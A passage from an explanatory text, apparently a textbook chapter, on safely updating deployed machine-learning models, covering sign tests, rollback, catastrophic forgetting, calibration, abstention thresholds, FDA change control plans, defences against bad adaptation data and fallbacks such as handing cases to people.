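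A strict test therefore protects against bad updates but also rejects some good ones. If an update corrects 10% of the answers and makes another 5% wrong, a team needs about 300 random examples to give it an 80% chance of passing this sign test. A team with fewer examples can run the updated copy alongside the original for a while, without acting on the copy's predictions, and label cases where the two disagree.

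After release, the team should keep the old parameters and their settings, such as confidence thresholds, and record which version made each prediction. Restoring the old version stops further damage but doesn't correct earlier decisions, so the team can use the record to find those that need review. If the shift is real, the old version may also perform badly, so the team may need a fallback as well as a rollback.

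### Old conditions and confidence

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance under old conditions after an update. Dymond lists three kinds of remedy: restricting how far the weights can move, keeping examples of earlier data, and changing the architecture to make room for new tasks. In Saeed and colleagues' tests on the smaller model, training without stored old examples lowered final accuracy by 4.8 points on average. Removing the release rule lowered it by only 1.2 points, so the rule was mainly a safeguard.

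This kind of forgetting arises when a team keeps updating a single model. It can't happen to a drone that starts from the same stored parameters at every site. Testing for it takes little work because the old data already have labels. Saeed and colleagues added only 20 examples to this test at each stage, so one error changed that stage's score by 5 percentage points, but most teams could use hundreds per stage.

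Confidence should be checked separately from accuracy. During adaptation, the loss on the support set can keep falling after the model gets every label right, because it keeps assigning those labels higher probabilities. Adapting on unlabelled data can also raise confidence, even while the model collapses to predicting one class. If the crew's copy has an average confidence of 97% but gets 16 out of 20 right, it is almost certainly over-confident, since 97% is above the upper end of the Wilson interval for its accuracy. An average confidence of 88% would be compatible with the same result.

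Thresholds for abstaining also have to change when the model is updated. Saeed and colleagues set a new threshold after the updates, using 160 labelled examples from each condition and aiming for at most 10% of the answers given to be wrong. On the financial tweets, the larger model then answered only 7% of inputs and got 27% of those wrong.

### Verifying and approving a model that changes

Updates complicate verification, as Dymond warned. Engineers normally test a fixed version, and the test results no longer apply after the parameters change. A meta-trained system may produce a different version at every site.

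A team can test the adaptation procedure, as well as the adapted models, by running the complete procedure on many held-out tasks and counting how often the result is unacceptable. If 100 independent tasks produce no failures, the true failure rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to tasks from the same distribution as those tested, so each adapted model still needs a check at its own site.

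The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has taken a related approach to medical devices. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices plan updates in advance. A manufacturer doesn't need a new marketing application for each change the plan covers, though some modifications still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The plan should describe the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance doesn't create legally enforceable duties.

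Such a plan suits only the kinds of change that the manufacturer can anticipate, because it has to describe them beforehand. For example, the maker of a scanner that adapts to each hospital could specify which parameters may change, how many labels each hospital must supply and what result the adapted version must achieve.

Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published guidance on these plans for software, aimed at harmonising national rules.

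How to regulate models that keep changing after deployment remains an open question. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them on the market. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) says the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper is for discussion only and sets no current requirements.

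### Control over the adaptation data

Whoever controls the adaptation data can influence the model, by accident or on purpose. Few-shot methods give each example a lot of weight. In a prototypical network with ten examples per class, each example contributes a tenth of its class's prototype, so one wrong label can shift the prototype noticeably.

Three defences help against both mistakes and manipulation:

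- Trusted data: the team accepts adaptation examples only from known sources and records who labelled them. The check set should come from a different source, or the same person could influence both the update and the test.
- Limits on updates: the team restricts which parameters can change and how far. It should measure the distance from the original model, because many small permitted steps can add up to a large change.
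- A frozen copy: the team keeps a version that no new data can alter, for comparison and rollback.

Each defence has a drawback. A tight limit also prevents the model from adapting to a large real shift, and a frozen copy gradually becomes outdated.

### Fallbacks for unforeseen conditions

If a team can't identify a shift or confirm that adaptation helped, it can still limit the damage. Dymond's options for unknown unknowns each preserve something different.

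| Fallback | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain when uncertain | Accuracy of the remaining answers, if uncertainty still tracks errors | Answers to the other inputs |
| Give a coarser answer | Some useful information | Detail |
| Hand over to a person | A complete service, if the person can judge the case | Time and staff |
| Collect labels | The chance to adapt later | Work now, with no immediate improvement |

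Abstention is the easiest option to automate, but it isn't reliable. Saeed and colleagues set a threshold meant to keep errors below 10%. With a learned uncertainty score, their smaller model answered 38% of shifted inputs. Its error rate exceeded the target in 5 of 27 tests, compared with 15 when using the highest probability alone. They note that no method can guarantee the error rate under an unseen shift.

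They also removed the correct answer from the list of options, which is like showing the model an object outside all known classes. Every remaining option was wrong, but the larger model, using their full method, abstained on only 41% of these inputs on average, with a range of 14% to 72% across three training runs. A drone team that relies on abstention should therefore also have a person review a random sample of the confident answers.

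A coarser answer can be safer because it needs less information. In one of Dymond's examples, the drone recognises that land is flooded but not what kind of land lies under the water. If a model gives 45% to flooded farmland, 40% to a flooded town and 15% to dry land, the total probability of "flooded" is 85%. Dymond expects a coarser answer to work only if the object isn't too far from the training data. Something unlike every known class may not fit any of the broader categories either.

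Handing photographs over to people requires enough staff. If the drone takes 1,000 photographs and the model answers only 38%, someone has to examine the other 620. If there isn't time to examine them all, the crew can start with those where a mistake would matter most, such as photographs that may show collapsed buildings.

Labels from this work can serve as a support set once there are enough to adapt the model and check the result on separate examples. The team can also use them as a new task the next time it meta-trains the model, so that training covers similar events.
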